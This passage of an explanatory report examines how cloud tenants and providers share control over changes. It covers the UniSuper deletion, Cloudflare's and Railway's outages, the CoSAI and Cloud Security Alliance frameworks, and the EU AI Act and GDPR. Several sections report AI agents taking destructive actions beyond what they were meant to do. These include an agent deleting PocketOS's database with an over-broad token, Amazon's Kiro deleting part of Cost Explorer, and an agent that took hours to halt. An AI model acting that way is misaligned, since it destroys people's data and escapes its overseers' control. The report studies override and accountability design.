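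In the last quarter of 2023, Google retired the tool and automated the task. That prevented anyone from making the same mistake again, but UniSuper's private cloud still had its end date. Google lists a manual review of all its VMware private clouds only among the steps it took after the deletion. If it had done that review when it retired the tool, it would probably have found the date in time.

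When the year was up, the system deleted the private cloud without telling UniSuper. Google warns customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so the system sent no warning. UniSuper needed a warning more than those customers do, because it had no other way to find out about the deletion.

Google says its services combine soft delete, advance notice and human involvement "as appropriate". Google and UniSuper had to rebuild UniSuper's private cloud, so it evidently had no usable soft delete. Railway had a similar gap when it applied a grace period to deletions made from its dashboard but not through its API.

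The teams worked around the clock for several days to restore the network and security settings as well as the applications and data. UniSuper's chief executive, Peter Chun, said that members would start to regain access on 9 May and would at first see balances as of 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). Investment and trading continued in the meantime. UniSuper had fully restored its services by 15 May, IT Brew (2024) reported.

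UniSuper (2024) credited backups at another provider with limiting data loss and speeding up the restoration. Google credited third-party backup software and backups in its own storage service in the same region. Neither company said how much data came from each source, so the case doesn't prove that UniSuper recovered because of the outside copy alone. Both sets of backups survived because deleting the private cloud didn't delete them.

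### Why one tenant can't stop a shared repair

UniSuper would surely have refused the deletion if Google had asked, and no other tenant would have suffered. But a tenant that refuses a repair to a shared server can put other tenants at risk. A physical server often runs virtual machines for several tenants, kept apart by a program called a hypervisor. A flaw in the hypervisor may let one tenant's software read another's data, and the provider can't update it for one tenant and leave the old version running for another on the same server.

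Even rare objections would block many repairs. Suppose 20 tenants share a server and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a repair on a given night. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the provider would have to leave almost two-thirds of such servers unrepaired that night. It could move the objectors' virtual machines elsewhere, but it would then need to keep a set of vulnerable servers for them.

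AWS faced this problem in September 2014, when it had to repair a flaw in the Xen hypervisor before the details became public on 1 October. Barr explained to customers in *EC2 Maintenance Update* that the repair meant restarting less than 10% of the machines in AWS's virtual server service. AWS told customers they couldn't avoid the restart by stopping and starting their virtual machines, according to iTnews' *Amazon forced to reboot EC2 to patch Xen bug*.

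Microsoft gave some Azure tenants a period in which they could choose when to restart their machines to protect them from a newly discovered processor flaw. When the flaw became public on 3 January 2018, Microsoft ended that period early and began restarting the remaining machines the same afternoon. A tenant that had planned its restart for the weekend had to accept an earlier one.

Both decisions seem right, because attackers can start using a flaw as soon as they know about it. But that reason applies only to urgent repairs. Providers also change shared systems to add features or capacity, and they can usually give tenants more time for those changes.

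### Notice and maintenance windows

Azure's normal rules give tenants some choice over when a restart happens. Microsoft's *Handling planned maintenance notifications* describes a period of about 35 days in which tenants can start the maintenance themselves. After that, Azure picks the time within a window of several days. A tenant's software can check for upcoming restarts and get 15 minutes' warning.

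A program can move visitors to another server in fifteen minutes, but an administrator who is asleep when the warning arrives probably can't respond in time. A tenant that runs agents should connect the warning to its own pause control. An agent that is moving files could then finish moving the current file and save a list of what it has done before the machine restarts.

The earlier notice may also fail to reach the customer. Azure shows it in the portal and sometimes emails the subscription's owners and administrators. If a tenant creates a virtual machine in a region where maintenance is already scheduled, the tenant gets no notice for that machine and has to look up its maintenance status.

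Many Azure updates don't need a restart and only freeze a virtual machine for a few seconds. Tenants on shared servers can't postpone these updates. A tenant that rents a whole physical server can postpone them for up to 35 days, after which Azure applies them anyway. Microsoft also reserves the right to override the tenant's schedule to fix a severe security flaw.

These delays may become harder to defend as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months, leaving administrators less time to prepare each repair. After a series of outages in November, the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said authorities believed the cause was companies' patching "on much larger scale". Patching may not explain the largest outage, at Microsoft.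 The company traced it to a network capacity upgrade and a hidden software bug, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

### Staged release

In a staged release, the provider changes a small part of its system, checks the result and then continues. AWS staggered its 2014 restarts so that no two regions or availability zones (separate groups of data centres within a region) went down at once. If a tenant has arranged its machines in groups, Azure can restart one group at a time, with at least 30 minutes between groups.

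An accident at the network company Cloudflare shows how much damage making changes gradually can avoid. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet so that traffic can reach them. On 20 February 2026, a new automated cleanup task was supposed to remove the blocks that customers no longer wanted. The task left a value blank, as Google employees had when they set up UniSuper's private cloud. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the server therefore returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

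An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, it would have finished in roughly two and a half more hours. The task was slow because it worked through the blocks one at a time, and no automatic check stopped it. Cloudflare promised to add a check that halts unusually fast or widespread changes. It has since announced that it has completed its wider programme for safer configuration changes.

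Some customers could reverse the damage themselves by announcing their addresses again in Cloudflare's dashboard. Laravel, which runs a hosting service, tried this at about 19:40 and found the option locked. It had to wait for Cloudflare, which restored its connection at 21:57, according to Laravel (2026). For some customers, the cleanup task had also deleted other settings, which the dashboard button couldn't restore. A provider that lets tenants undo its mistakes should test that feature on settings that are partly missing.

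Staged release also works poorly when a fault takes a long time to appear. One of the bugs behind Microsoft's November outage went undetected for three months, and UniSuper's private cloud worked normally for a year. A 30-minute pause would not have caught either fault. In UniSuper's case, searching for unexpected end dates would have been far more useful than watching for errors.

### Separate regions and data held elsewhere

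Keeping regions separate limited the Cost Explorer outage to one region but helped UniSuper less. The fund said it had duplicated its systems in two "geographies" and that the deletion removed both copies. Google later said the private cloud covered two zones in a single region, and UniSuper now refers readers to Google's account for the technical details. Duplicates in different buildings protect against a fire or a power cut, but a single deletion could remove both of these because they belonged to one private cloud.

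Having systems at another provider isn't always enough either. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, the platform that hosted PocketOS. Railway was the customer this time, and got no warning. According to Railway's incident report, Google restored account access within ten minutes of Railway finding the cause. But the disks, servers and network had to be recovered separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

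Some of Railway's customers had programs on AWS or on Railway's own machines. Those programs kept running throughout, but after a while nobody could reach them. Railway's network kept a temporary list of where each program was, and when the list expired, the network had to fetch a new one from a system on Google Cloud. A tenant that pays for a second provider should test it by cutting off the first one completely, including its logins and network directories.

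### Incident reports

After an event like this, tenants depend on the provider to tell them what happened, because they usually can't inspect its internal logs. Cloudflare published the faulty code and a minute-by-minute timeline. Google's account of the UniSuper deletion is detailed enough for other customers to ask whether they have a similar hidden end date. But when InfoQ (2026) covered Railway's suspension, Google had given no public explanation. Amazon's public reply about Kiro came about two months after the outage, in response to a newspaper story.

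Outsiders find it especially hard to establish what part AI played. In March 2026, the press reported a series of outages at Amazon. According to CNBC's reporting, as retold by Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said the outages affected its retail site, not AWS, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A useful incident report would state which tool made or suggested the change, what permissions it had and who approved it.

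A report on a failure can help tenants prepare for future ones, but any compensation depends on their contracts and the law.

### Where a tenant's veto could work

A veto is most reasonable when a change affects one tenant's resources and delaying it would do little harm to other tenants. Whether a veto is reasonable also depends on the provider's reason for the change.

| Change by the provider | Who bears the cost of a delay | Control a tenant could have |
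|---|---|---|
| Delete one tenant's private cloud | Mainly the provider, which can't reuse the machines | Confirmation, then a waiting period |
| Withdraw one tenant's internet addresses | Usually only the provider | Confirmation and a working undo |
| Update a server rented by one tenant | Mainly that tenant | Choice of date, up to a limit |
| Repair a server that several tenants share | Every tenant on it | Notice and some choice of restart time |
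| Change a shared service such as Cost Explorer | Everyone who uses the service | Staged release and an incident report |
| Suspend an account suspected of abuse | Possibly the abuser's victims | Fast human review, with the data kept |

Providers are already giving tenants more control over private clouds. Google says customers now control the setup process that its staff used to handle for UniSuper. In July 2025, Microsoft introduced self-service maintenance scheduling for its own VMware private clouds (rvandenbedem, 2025, *Take Control of Your Azure VMware Solution Maintenance Schedule*).

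A customer's veto over deletion needs a limit, since a customer that stops paying and never replies can't occupy a provider's machines forever. But the provider can switch the machines off, keep the data for a few weeks and try to reach several contacts before deleting anything. If UniSuper's systems had only been switched off, it would have noticed within minutes, and Google could have switched them back on.

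Giving customers a veto over suspension is harder, because someone using an account to attack others would veto it too. The provider may have to suspend an account before consulting the customer. It can still treat a long-standing business customer differently from a new account, for example by having a person check before an automated system suspends the business. Railway's eight-hour outage also shows that lifting a suspension doesn't by itself undo its effects. A provider that suspends accounts automatically should be able to restart everything it stopped, in the right order, without leaving the customer to recover each part.

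## The CoSAI and Cloud Security Alliance frameworks for dividing responsibility

After PocketOS lost its database, Crane blamed Railway for tokens that could delete anything, and Railway replied that narrower tokens existed. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to an engineer's access settings. In mid-2026, two industry groups published frameworks for deciding who is responsible for what before an incident occurs. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its framework on 26 May, with contributions from Cisco, Meta, IBM, Anthropic and others. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, released its own on 22 June.

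Neither framework is legally binding. They are most likely to matter when a customer copies their assignments of responsibility into a contract, so it's worth checking whether those assignments are clear enough to use in one.

### One accountable party for each job

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) splits an AI system into five layers. A companion article, CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), gives the example of a financial firm whose agent negotiates contracts with suppliers. For that agent, the layers would cover roughly these jobs:

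- AI Business and Usage: deciding what the agent may negotiate and which financial regulations apply.
- AI Information: deciding which data the agent may read or keep.
- AI Application: building the limits on what the agent can agree to.
- AI Platform: running the servers, the sign-in system and the model.
- AI Model Provider: training the model and documenting its known weaknesses.

CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party". In ordinary management usage, the accountable party answers for the result, while the responsible party does the work. CoSAI makes application developers responsible for building a way to override an agent, and makes the organisation that uses the agent accountable for override policies and training. A financial firm that uses an agent would therefore answer for whether the staff on duty know when to stop it.

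This division helps most when several controls fail at once. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data, CoSAI's scheme makes the model provider responsible for the model's vulnerability to such tricks and the platform provider responsible for isolation between tenants. The application developer is responsible for the missing input checks, and the organisation for giving the chatbot access to the data. Each can start fixing its own part without waiting for another to admit fault.

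The customer's share also depends on the type of service. CoSAI describes four:

- AI-SaaS is a finished application, such as Microsoft Copilot.
- AI-PaaS supplies models and tools for building an application.
- Agent-PaaS is a platform for building and coordinating agents.
- Under IaaS, the customer runs the whole AI system on rented machines.

On Agent-PaaS, the provider supplies the override mechanisms and monitoring dashboards, and the customer sets the override policies and escalation rules. Azure SRE Agent is closer to AI-SaaS because Microsoft supplies it ready-made, but Microsoft similarly builds the approval step and the tenant decides when to use it. Microsoft sets new response plans to Autonomous by default, which a tenant may never notice, and CoSAI doesn't say who is responsible for the default setting.

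CoSAI's summary chart of these divisions gives the platform layer in IaaS two labels that appear to conflict. One is "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full customer accountability with no default controls from the provider. The other is "provider-managed", which it defines as owned and operated by the provider. Presumably each label describes only that party's part of the layer, but a customer that copied the chart into a contract would have two owners for the same layer.

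### Six levels of autonomy

CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5, on a scale it adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | CoSAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does all the work | Give information | Search |
| L1 | Starts each action | Take single steps | Code completion |
| L2 | Approves plans | Act after approval | Document drafting |
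| L3 | Watches the work | Act within set limits | Automated testing |
| L4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Scheduled reports |
| L5 | Checks afterwards | Decide across domains | Research agents |

At L0 and L1, the user's organisation is accountable for everything the agent does. At L2 and L3, the application developer becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour. At L4 and L5, the developer shares that accountability with the "agentic provider", the company that supplies the software in which the agent plans and uses its tools. The user's organisation remains accountable for the agent's boundaries and for deciding when a person steps in. For L5 agents, CoSAI tells organisations to demand contract clauses on accountability for decisions that cross domains.

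The scale measures how independently an agent works, not how much damage it can do. An L2 agent with an account-wide token can delete a database if a reviewer approves the wrong plan, while an L4 agent that only writes scheduled reports can't. A tenant therefore also needs to grade each operation by risk, as AWS advises builders to do.

A smaller problem is that CoSAI also numbers its layers L1 to L5, so "L4" in a contract could mean the AI platform or an agent that works alone. Many of the companies that need the autonomy scale are also unfamiliar with it. A Cloud Security Alliance article that CoSAI drew on estimated, from surveys and conversations with practitioners, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy.

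### Five tiers of intervention

CoSAI wants every autonomous agent to have "immediate human intervention capability". Its example table has five tiers, and the times in it are best read as upper limits.

| Tier | Trigger | Intervention | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Minor threshold breach | Soft guidance | No set time | Automated |
| T2 | Agent nears a boundary | Active redirect | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
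| T3 | Policy breach | Pause and review | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4 | Safety violation | Immediate halt | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Existential risk | Emergency shutdown | Immediate | Security chief or executive |

The table doesn't define when response time starts or ends. In the earlier file-moving example, the administrator could disable the agent with one click, but its token for the file service worked for another 38 minutes. One party could report a ten-second response even though the other's files were still disappearing. A contract should measure response time from the first alert to the agent's last successful action.

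The fastest responses also depend on the most senior people, who are often the hardest to reach. An incident commander who is asleep can't read an alert, judge it and order a halt in ten seconds. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its misbehaving agent in September, even with a person already investigating. These response times are realistic only if the executive approves a rule in advance and a program carries out the halt. The executive can then decide whether the agent may resume.

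For decisions that can't be automated, SecureWorld's *Who Owns the Cloud Incident at 2 AM?* suggests a table that is more useful during a night-time incident than a responsibility diagram. For each critical action, the table lists the person who decides, an operator who can carry out the decision, a backup for each, and what the action requires from the provider. A company that filled in this table for Agent 365 would learn before an incident that its AI Administrator may lack the access to stop an agent running on Azure.

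CoSAI's framework requires more testing as agents become more autonomous. L0 and L1 agents need no override tests, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, organisations must test their overrides every quarter and document the results. At L4 and L5, they must test the kill switch "monthly or after each deployment" and rehearse escalation through all five tiers.

A quarter is a long time between tests of products that Microsoft and AWS revise every few weeks. A change made the day after a test could leave the override broken for almost three months before anyone noticed. The "or" in the monthly rule also lets a company that deploys its agent once a year test the switch only once a year, although its staff, tokens and connected services keep changing. Testing monthly and after each deployment would be safer.

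The minimum evidence that CoSAI tells customers to collect from agentic providers has a similar weakness. It includes documents describing the override mechanism but not the results of using it, so a customer should also ask for measured stopping times. None of the tests in the framework involves restoring anything, so a company could pass them all and still be unable to recover a deleted database.

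### Where CoSAI's assignments conflict

The developer and the agentic provider break CoSAI's rule of one accountable party when they share accountability at L4 and L5. The evidence requirements also list two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, proposes dividing activities further until each has one owner. For example, if an application on one company's servers calls a model on another's, keeping the application running and keeping the model available are separate activities. Chuvala sells consulting on such mappings, but the method is sound for failures that happen separately and leave separate evidence.

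Responsibility for an agent's bad decision is harder to divide. Suppose the financial firm's agent accepts a five-year contract when it had authority for only one year. The provider's planning software may have dropped the limit during a long negotiation. The developer may have written the limit as an instruction to the model instead of enforcing it in code, and the model may have misread the draft. The firm can decide in advance which party is responsible for each fault, but it would still need one party to answer for the contract, because all three faults combined to produce it.

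The other conflict is over who builds the override. CoSAI assigns the job to application developers in its guidance on agent applications, but to the platform provider in its table for Agent-PaaS. Its list of roles also leans towards the provider, which has "primary responsibility" for safety controls when an agent uses tools, while the developer has only a supporting role.

These assignments are compatible if the provider builds a general stop and the developer connects it to everything the agent can start. But each party may assume the other has made the connection. Suppose a shop builds a refund agent on such a platform. An employee presses the platform's stop button and the agent's run ends, but the shop's own code has already queued 300 refunds, which the payment system processes overnight. The provider can truthfully report that its override worked. To prevent such failures, the contract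 should list what a stop must cover, including queued work, and name who cancels each part.

### An owner who can't pass it on

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) addresses shared accountability by introducing an Agent Owner with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can hire contractors or let the agent hand work to sub-agents, but is still accountable for what they do.

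Agent 3SRM extends the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which assigns 247 security objectives to five roles in the supply chain: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. It maps those assignments onto ten layers of an agent system. According to the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge. Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

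The public page for each paper has an abstract followed by the notice "Resource unavailable". The abstracts give the roles, the groups of layers and the idea of the Agent Owner, but they don't show which role holds which control in each layer, or how to identify the owner when several companies have a claim.

Identifying the owner is easy when a tenant builds or chooses an agent, gives it credentials and sets it to work. It is harder when a provider's agent makes a mistake, such as Azure SRE Agent restarting the wrong service in Autonomous mode, because the tenant switched the agent on but Microsoft wrote it and chose the default. When Kiro deleted part of Cost Explorer, Amazon was clearly the owner because its customers had no part in the decision.

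An ordinary program deleted UniSuper's private cloud, so there was no Agent Owner, but UniSuper still needed someone at Google to be accountable for the program. A rule that named an owner for any automation able to delete a customer's resources would have covered both AI agents and ordinary programs, without anyone first having to decide whether the software counted as an agent.

### What Microsoft and AWS publish

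Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model is simpler, with three layers (platform, application and usage). Duties shift between Microsoft and the customer across SaaS, PaaS and IaaS, and security duties generally fall to whoever performs the task. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with SaaS products such as Copilot, which leave them the least to secure. Even then, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures the data going in and out, according to Microsoft's summary of the model.

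Microsoft's model has no section on agents, and it doesn't assign anyone responsibility for overriding, approving or undoing their actions. Recovery appears only as one stage in a general security lifecycle. The omission is understandable because the version CoSAI cites dates from September 2024, before Microsoft offered Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft now sells several ways to stop an agent, and the model should cover them.

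CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published an AI shared responsibility model. AWS still seems to divide duties product by product. One such product is AgentCore, its service for running customers' agents. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for isolation, operating-system patches, the network and availability. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, its permissions, the commands it runs and protection against prompt injection.

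AWS also offers a managed "harness", which runs the agent's cycle of reasoning and tool use for the customer. AWS's *Security and access controls* adds the harness's own code to AWS's duties but warns that the harness doesn't "enforce behavioral constraints on the agent". Neither list of duties mentions stopping an agent, approving its actions or undoing them. In CoSAI's Agent-PaaS, by contrast, the provider supplies the override, so a tenant that had read only CoSAI's framework might assume that AWS had accepted this duty.

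AWS publishes a matrix for grading an agent's autonomy. According to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026), the matrix helps organisations decide how strict their controls should be. The matrix is useful for designing controls, but it doesn't specify who has to supply them.

### Applying the frameworks to the Railway deletion

PocketOS used the agent, so in CoSAI's terms it is the deploying organisation. Cursor built Anthropic's model into a product and supplied the software that ran the agent, so it is both application developer and agentic provider. Those two roles share accountability at L4 and L5, but it does not need dividing here because Cursor fills both.

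Railway is difficult to classify. CoSAI defines a platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure or services for running AI models, but Railway only hosted the database that the agent deleted here, so strictly it has no role. This is a serious gap for cloud customers, because an agent often does its damage on a platform that had no part in building or running the agent. The table still treats Railway as a platform provider, and assumes that PocketOS was the Agent Owner.

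| Control | CoSAI | Agent 3SRM | Who could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Railway supplies the permission system; PocketOS is accountable for access | PocketOS | Railway, by offering a token for domains only; PocketOS, by keeping the token out of the agent's reach |
| Approval | Cursor builds it; PocketOS sets the policy | PocketOS | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Undo | Assigned to nobody | PocketOS | Railway, by delaying deletions through the API |
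| Recovery | PocketOS maintains the incident plan | PocketOS | PocketOS, with a recent outside copy; Railway, with separate backups |

The frameworks differ on who is accountable for the agent's behaviour as a whole. The agent was at L3 if Crane was watching it work, and probably at L4 if he had left it alone. CoSAI would hold Cursor accountable at either level, whereas under Agent 3SRM PocketOS would be accountable for all of the agent's behaviour.

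CoSAI's intervention tiers wouldn't have saved the database. The deletion took nine seconds, so a T4 halt at the ten-second limit would have come a second too late, even if an alarm had gone off the moment the agent sent the command. Even an instant halt doesn't cancel a command that Railway has already accepted. AWS likewise warns that agents can carry out an unintended action "before a human can intervene". A ten-second limit would work well against a long series of smaller mistakes, because the file-moving agent, at 12 actions a minute, could take only two more actions before it was stopped.

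A single destructive command needs either an approval step before it runs or a way to undo it afterward. Undo is the only control in the table that CoSAI does not assign to anyone.

### The power to prevent harm, or the decision to deploy

Each duty can be assigned to the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the "least-cost avoider". *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists this as a consideration in choosing AI regulation. Suppose a platform has 2,000 tenants, and a waiting period for deletions would cost the provider $100,000 a year. Protecting themselves instead would cost the tenants $300 each, or $600,000 a year in total, and some would forget to do it, so the provider should build the waiting period.

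By the same test, other controls fall to the tenant. PocketOS could have removed an unused token from a file in a minute, while Railway couldn't know that the file existed. A tenant also knows which of its databases its customers depend on, but a provider would have to ask.

The other approach is to hold whoever deployed the agent accountable, as when Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The deployer chose the task, gave the agent its access and expected to profit from its work. The people affected are also likely to know only the deployer. Drivers who couldn't collect their cars that Saturday had a booking with a rental firm and had probably never heard of Cursor or Railway.

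Deploying an agent is a poor reason to give a company duties it can't carry out. PocketOS couldn't add a waiting period to Railway's API, however accountable it was. AWS warns that excessive approval requests shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail". A small company can end up in the same position if it is held responsible for everything an agent does on someone else's platform.

Assigning duties according to power can give customers an incentive to supervise their agents less. The policy organisation interface proposes a five-level scale on which liability moves from users to developers as agents become more independent, much as accountability does on CoSAI's scale. It reasons that users have less control over such agents and developers are better placed to prevent harm. But the customer often chooses how much freedom to give an agent, so on either scale it could reduce its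 own responsibility by granting more. CoSAI reduces this problem by keeping the customer accountable for the agent's boundaries, but a vendor would still have good reason to object if a customer switched off approval and then blamed the agent.

It seems best to separate responsibility for building a control from responsibility for using it. The company that runs a system should have to build the controls that only it can provide, such as scoped tokens, a waiting period and a stop that takes effect quickly. The deployer should have to choose narrow permissions, switch the controls on and test them. The deployer should also answer to its own customers first, then recover the cost from any provider that failed to supply a control it was responsible for. In PocketOS's case, Railway would have been responsible for providing the waiting period, and PocketOS for keeping a recent backup outside Railway.

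That arrangement works only if the deployer can make the provider pay. SiliconANGLE argued in September 2026 that an accountability model for agents has to settle who controls the agent, who can show what it did and who bears the cost of a failure. CoSAI explicitly leaves cost to regulation, contracts and each organisation's policies.

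## The EU AI Act, data-protection law and cloud contracts

The two main European laws that affect control over agents are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act will require that people be able to stop and override certain AI systems, and the GDPR governs personal data. Neither gives a tenant a general right to stop, inspect or undo what an agent does in its cloud. Most tenants have to rely on their contracts, and AWS's standard contract leaves the customer with almost all of the loss.

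### Stopping and overriding under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops an AI system, but in cloud computing the word means the company that runs the platform. Microsoft is the provider in both senses for Azure SRE Agent. In PocketOS's case, the Act's provider would be Cursor, not Railway, and PocketOS would be the "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system.

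Article 14 governs how the developer designs a high-risk system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer uses it.

| Control | Article 14: the developer must provide | Article 26: the deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A way to halt the system safely | Suspend use if the system may endanger people |
| Review | Means to monitor the system and interpret its output | Assign trained staff and keep logs for at least six months |
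| Reversal | Means to override or reverse the output | No separate duty |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text current to 27 July 2026, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Most stop controls on today's clouds offer less than this. For example, if an administrator disables an agent's identity just after the agent has detached a disk, the agent stops but the server may not work. However, the article sets no time limit for stopping.

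Article 14's rule on reversing a system's output may not require a way to undo the effects of that output. If a system scores loan applicants, its output is a score, which a person can reverse by entering another. If an agent deletes a volume, the output could mean either the command or the loss of the data. Article 14 doesn't mention backups or restoration, so a developer could argue that the deployer only needs a way to overrule the agent's decision. The article also doesn't require approval before each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

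The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version that predates the July 2026 amendments, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". A company whose AI Administrator can't stop an agent running on Azure would struggle to meet that standard. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, much longer than some cloud histories last. Azure SQL Database, for example, shows tuning changes for only 21 days. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and a tenant using a finished application may not hold them.

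A deployer must suspend a system and inform the developer and the authorities when using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a company's bookings wouldn't usually count as such a danger.

None of this is binding yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The duties for AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

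### Is a cloud-operations agent high-risk?

The closest entry in Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure. An agent must meet both parts of that description to be covered.

A large public cloud may well count as critical digital infrastructure. DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's explanation, which relies on a list that includes cloud computing, from an EU directive on essential services. But a tenant's agent usually manages the tenant's own servers, not the cloud itself, so it might fail even this part of the test.

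The second part excludes most operations agents, because a safety component has to protect people or the infrastructure directly. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not high-risk. Its examples don't include restarting servers, but restarting prod-api to free its memory is much closer to optimising a network than to controlling a fire alarm. An agent that does this is probably not high-risk, even if it acts without approval.

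An agent could count as high-risk if the tenant were an electricity company. The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about matters such as shutdown procedures. It exempts a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check, though the difference between the two is hard to see. It also exempts a system that warns of outages, partly because the system doesn't act by itself. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that restarted grid-control servers on its own.

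AWS (2026) states in its Service Terms, published on 11 May, that its AI services, including DevOps Agent, are not intended for critical systems whose failure could cause serious injury or property damage. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The electricity company could therefore have to provide the safe stop itself for software that AWS wrote.

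If the online shop ran a second agent on the same platform to screen job applicants, that agent would almost certainly be high-risk, because Annex III also lists recruitment. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the employment entry broadly. It adds that a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them.

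The employment entry could even cover an operations agent. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), it includes assigning shifts based on workers' past punctuality, but not trivial matters such as lunch times. An agent that gave night duty to the engineers who had answered past alerts fastest might therefore be high-risk. Its power to restart every server the company owns would not affect that classification.

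These classifications are still uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Ranking 20 job applications attracts more legal control than deleting a company's database because the Act is mainly meant to protect people who can't protect themselves. A job applicant can't choose the employer's agent or limit its permissions, whereas a tenant can do both. But a tenant's failure also affects outsiders. The drivers who couldn't collect their rental cars had no more say over PocketOS's agent than an applicant has over a recruiter's.

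### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR already applies, and it covers personal data whether or not the AI system is high-risk. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its customers' addresses, and its cloud provider is normally a processor.

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the processor handles personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If the provider's own automation deleted those addresses by mistake, the shop could argue that it had given no instruction to delete them. A European customer in UniSuper's position could make the same argument about any personal data in its private cloud. But if the shop's own agent sends a valid deletion command, the provider can reasonably treat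 it as the shop's instruction.

But an instruction doesn't have to be a decision about a particular action, and cloud providers write many of the instructions themselves. In AWS's Service Terms, the customer agrees and "instructs" that AWS may use content from certain AI services to improve those services, unless the customer opts out. A customer can therefore give an instruction by accepting the terms, even if nobody at the company has read that clause.

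Article 28 also requires the processor to supply evidence of its compliance and allow audits, which helps a tenant find out what happened. It doesn't require an approval step or a stop button, or let one tenant veto an update to a shared server. It also doesn't cover firewall rules or server settings that contain no personal data.

Article 32 of the GDPR, on security, comes closer to a duty to reverse an agent's actions. It requires controllers and processors, where appropriate, to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a technical incident. A business that gave an agent access to customer records without a usable backup would struggle to defend that choice. The article does not specify who keeps the backup, which leaves the tenant and the provider to decide.

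Article 22 of the GDPR protects people affected by decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

Rejecting a job applicant is usually a decision about a person, unlike restarting a server. Suppose the shop's recruitment agent rejects 150 people on a Friday night. If one of them validly asks for human intervention, the shop needs to find the reasons for the decision, give the case to someone with the power to change it, and put the applicant back on the list. The applicant's right therefore requires the shop to be able to review and reverse this agent's decisions, but not to be able to stop the agent before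 it has rejected all 150.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to the shop even if a recruiter has to click "Approve". In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. If a recruiter approves every rejection out of habit, as tired reviewers may, the rejections could likewise count as automated decisions. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the AI researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggested that companies planning oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR.

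### When backups keep too much

A tenant that wants to reverse an agent's mistakes has a reason to keep old copies for as long as possible, but Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the tenant no longer needs it. The tenant normally has to respond within a month, and the GDPR sets no separate deadline for backups. Railway's 48-hour waiting period is well within that month, but its off-site disaster backups may be kept longer.

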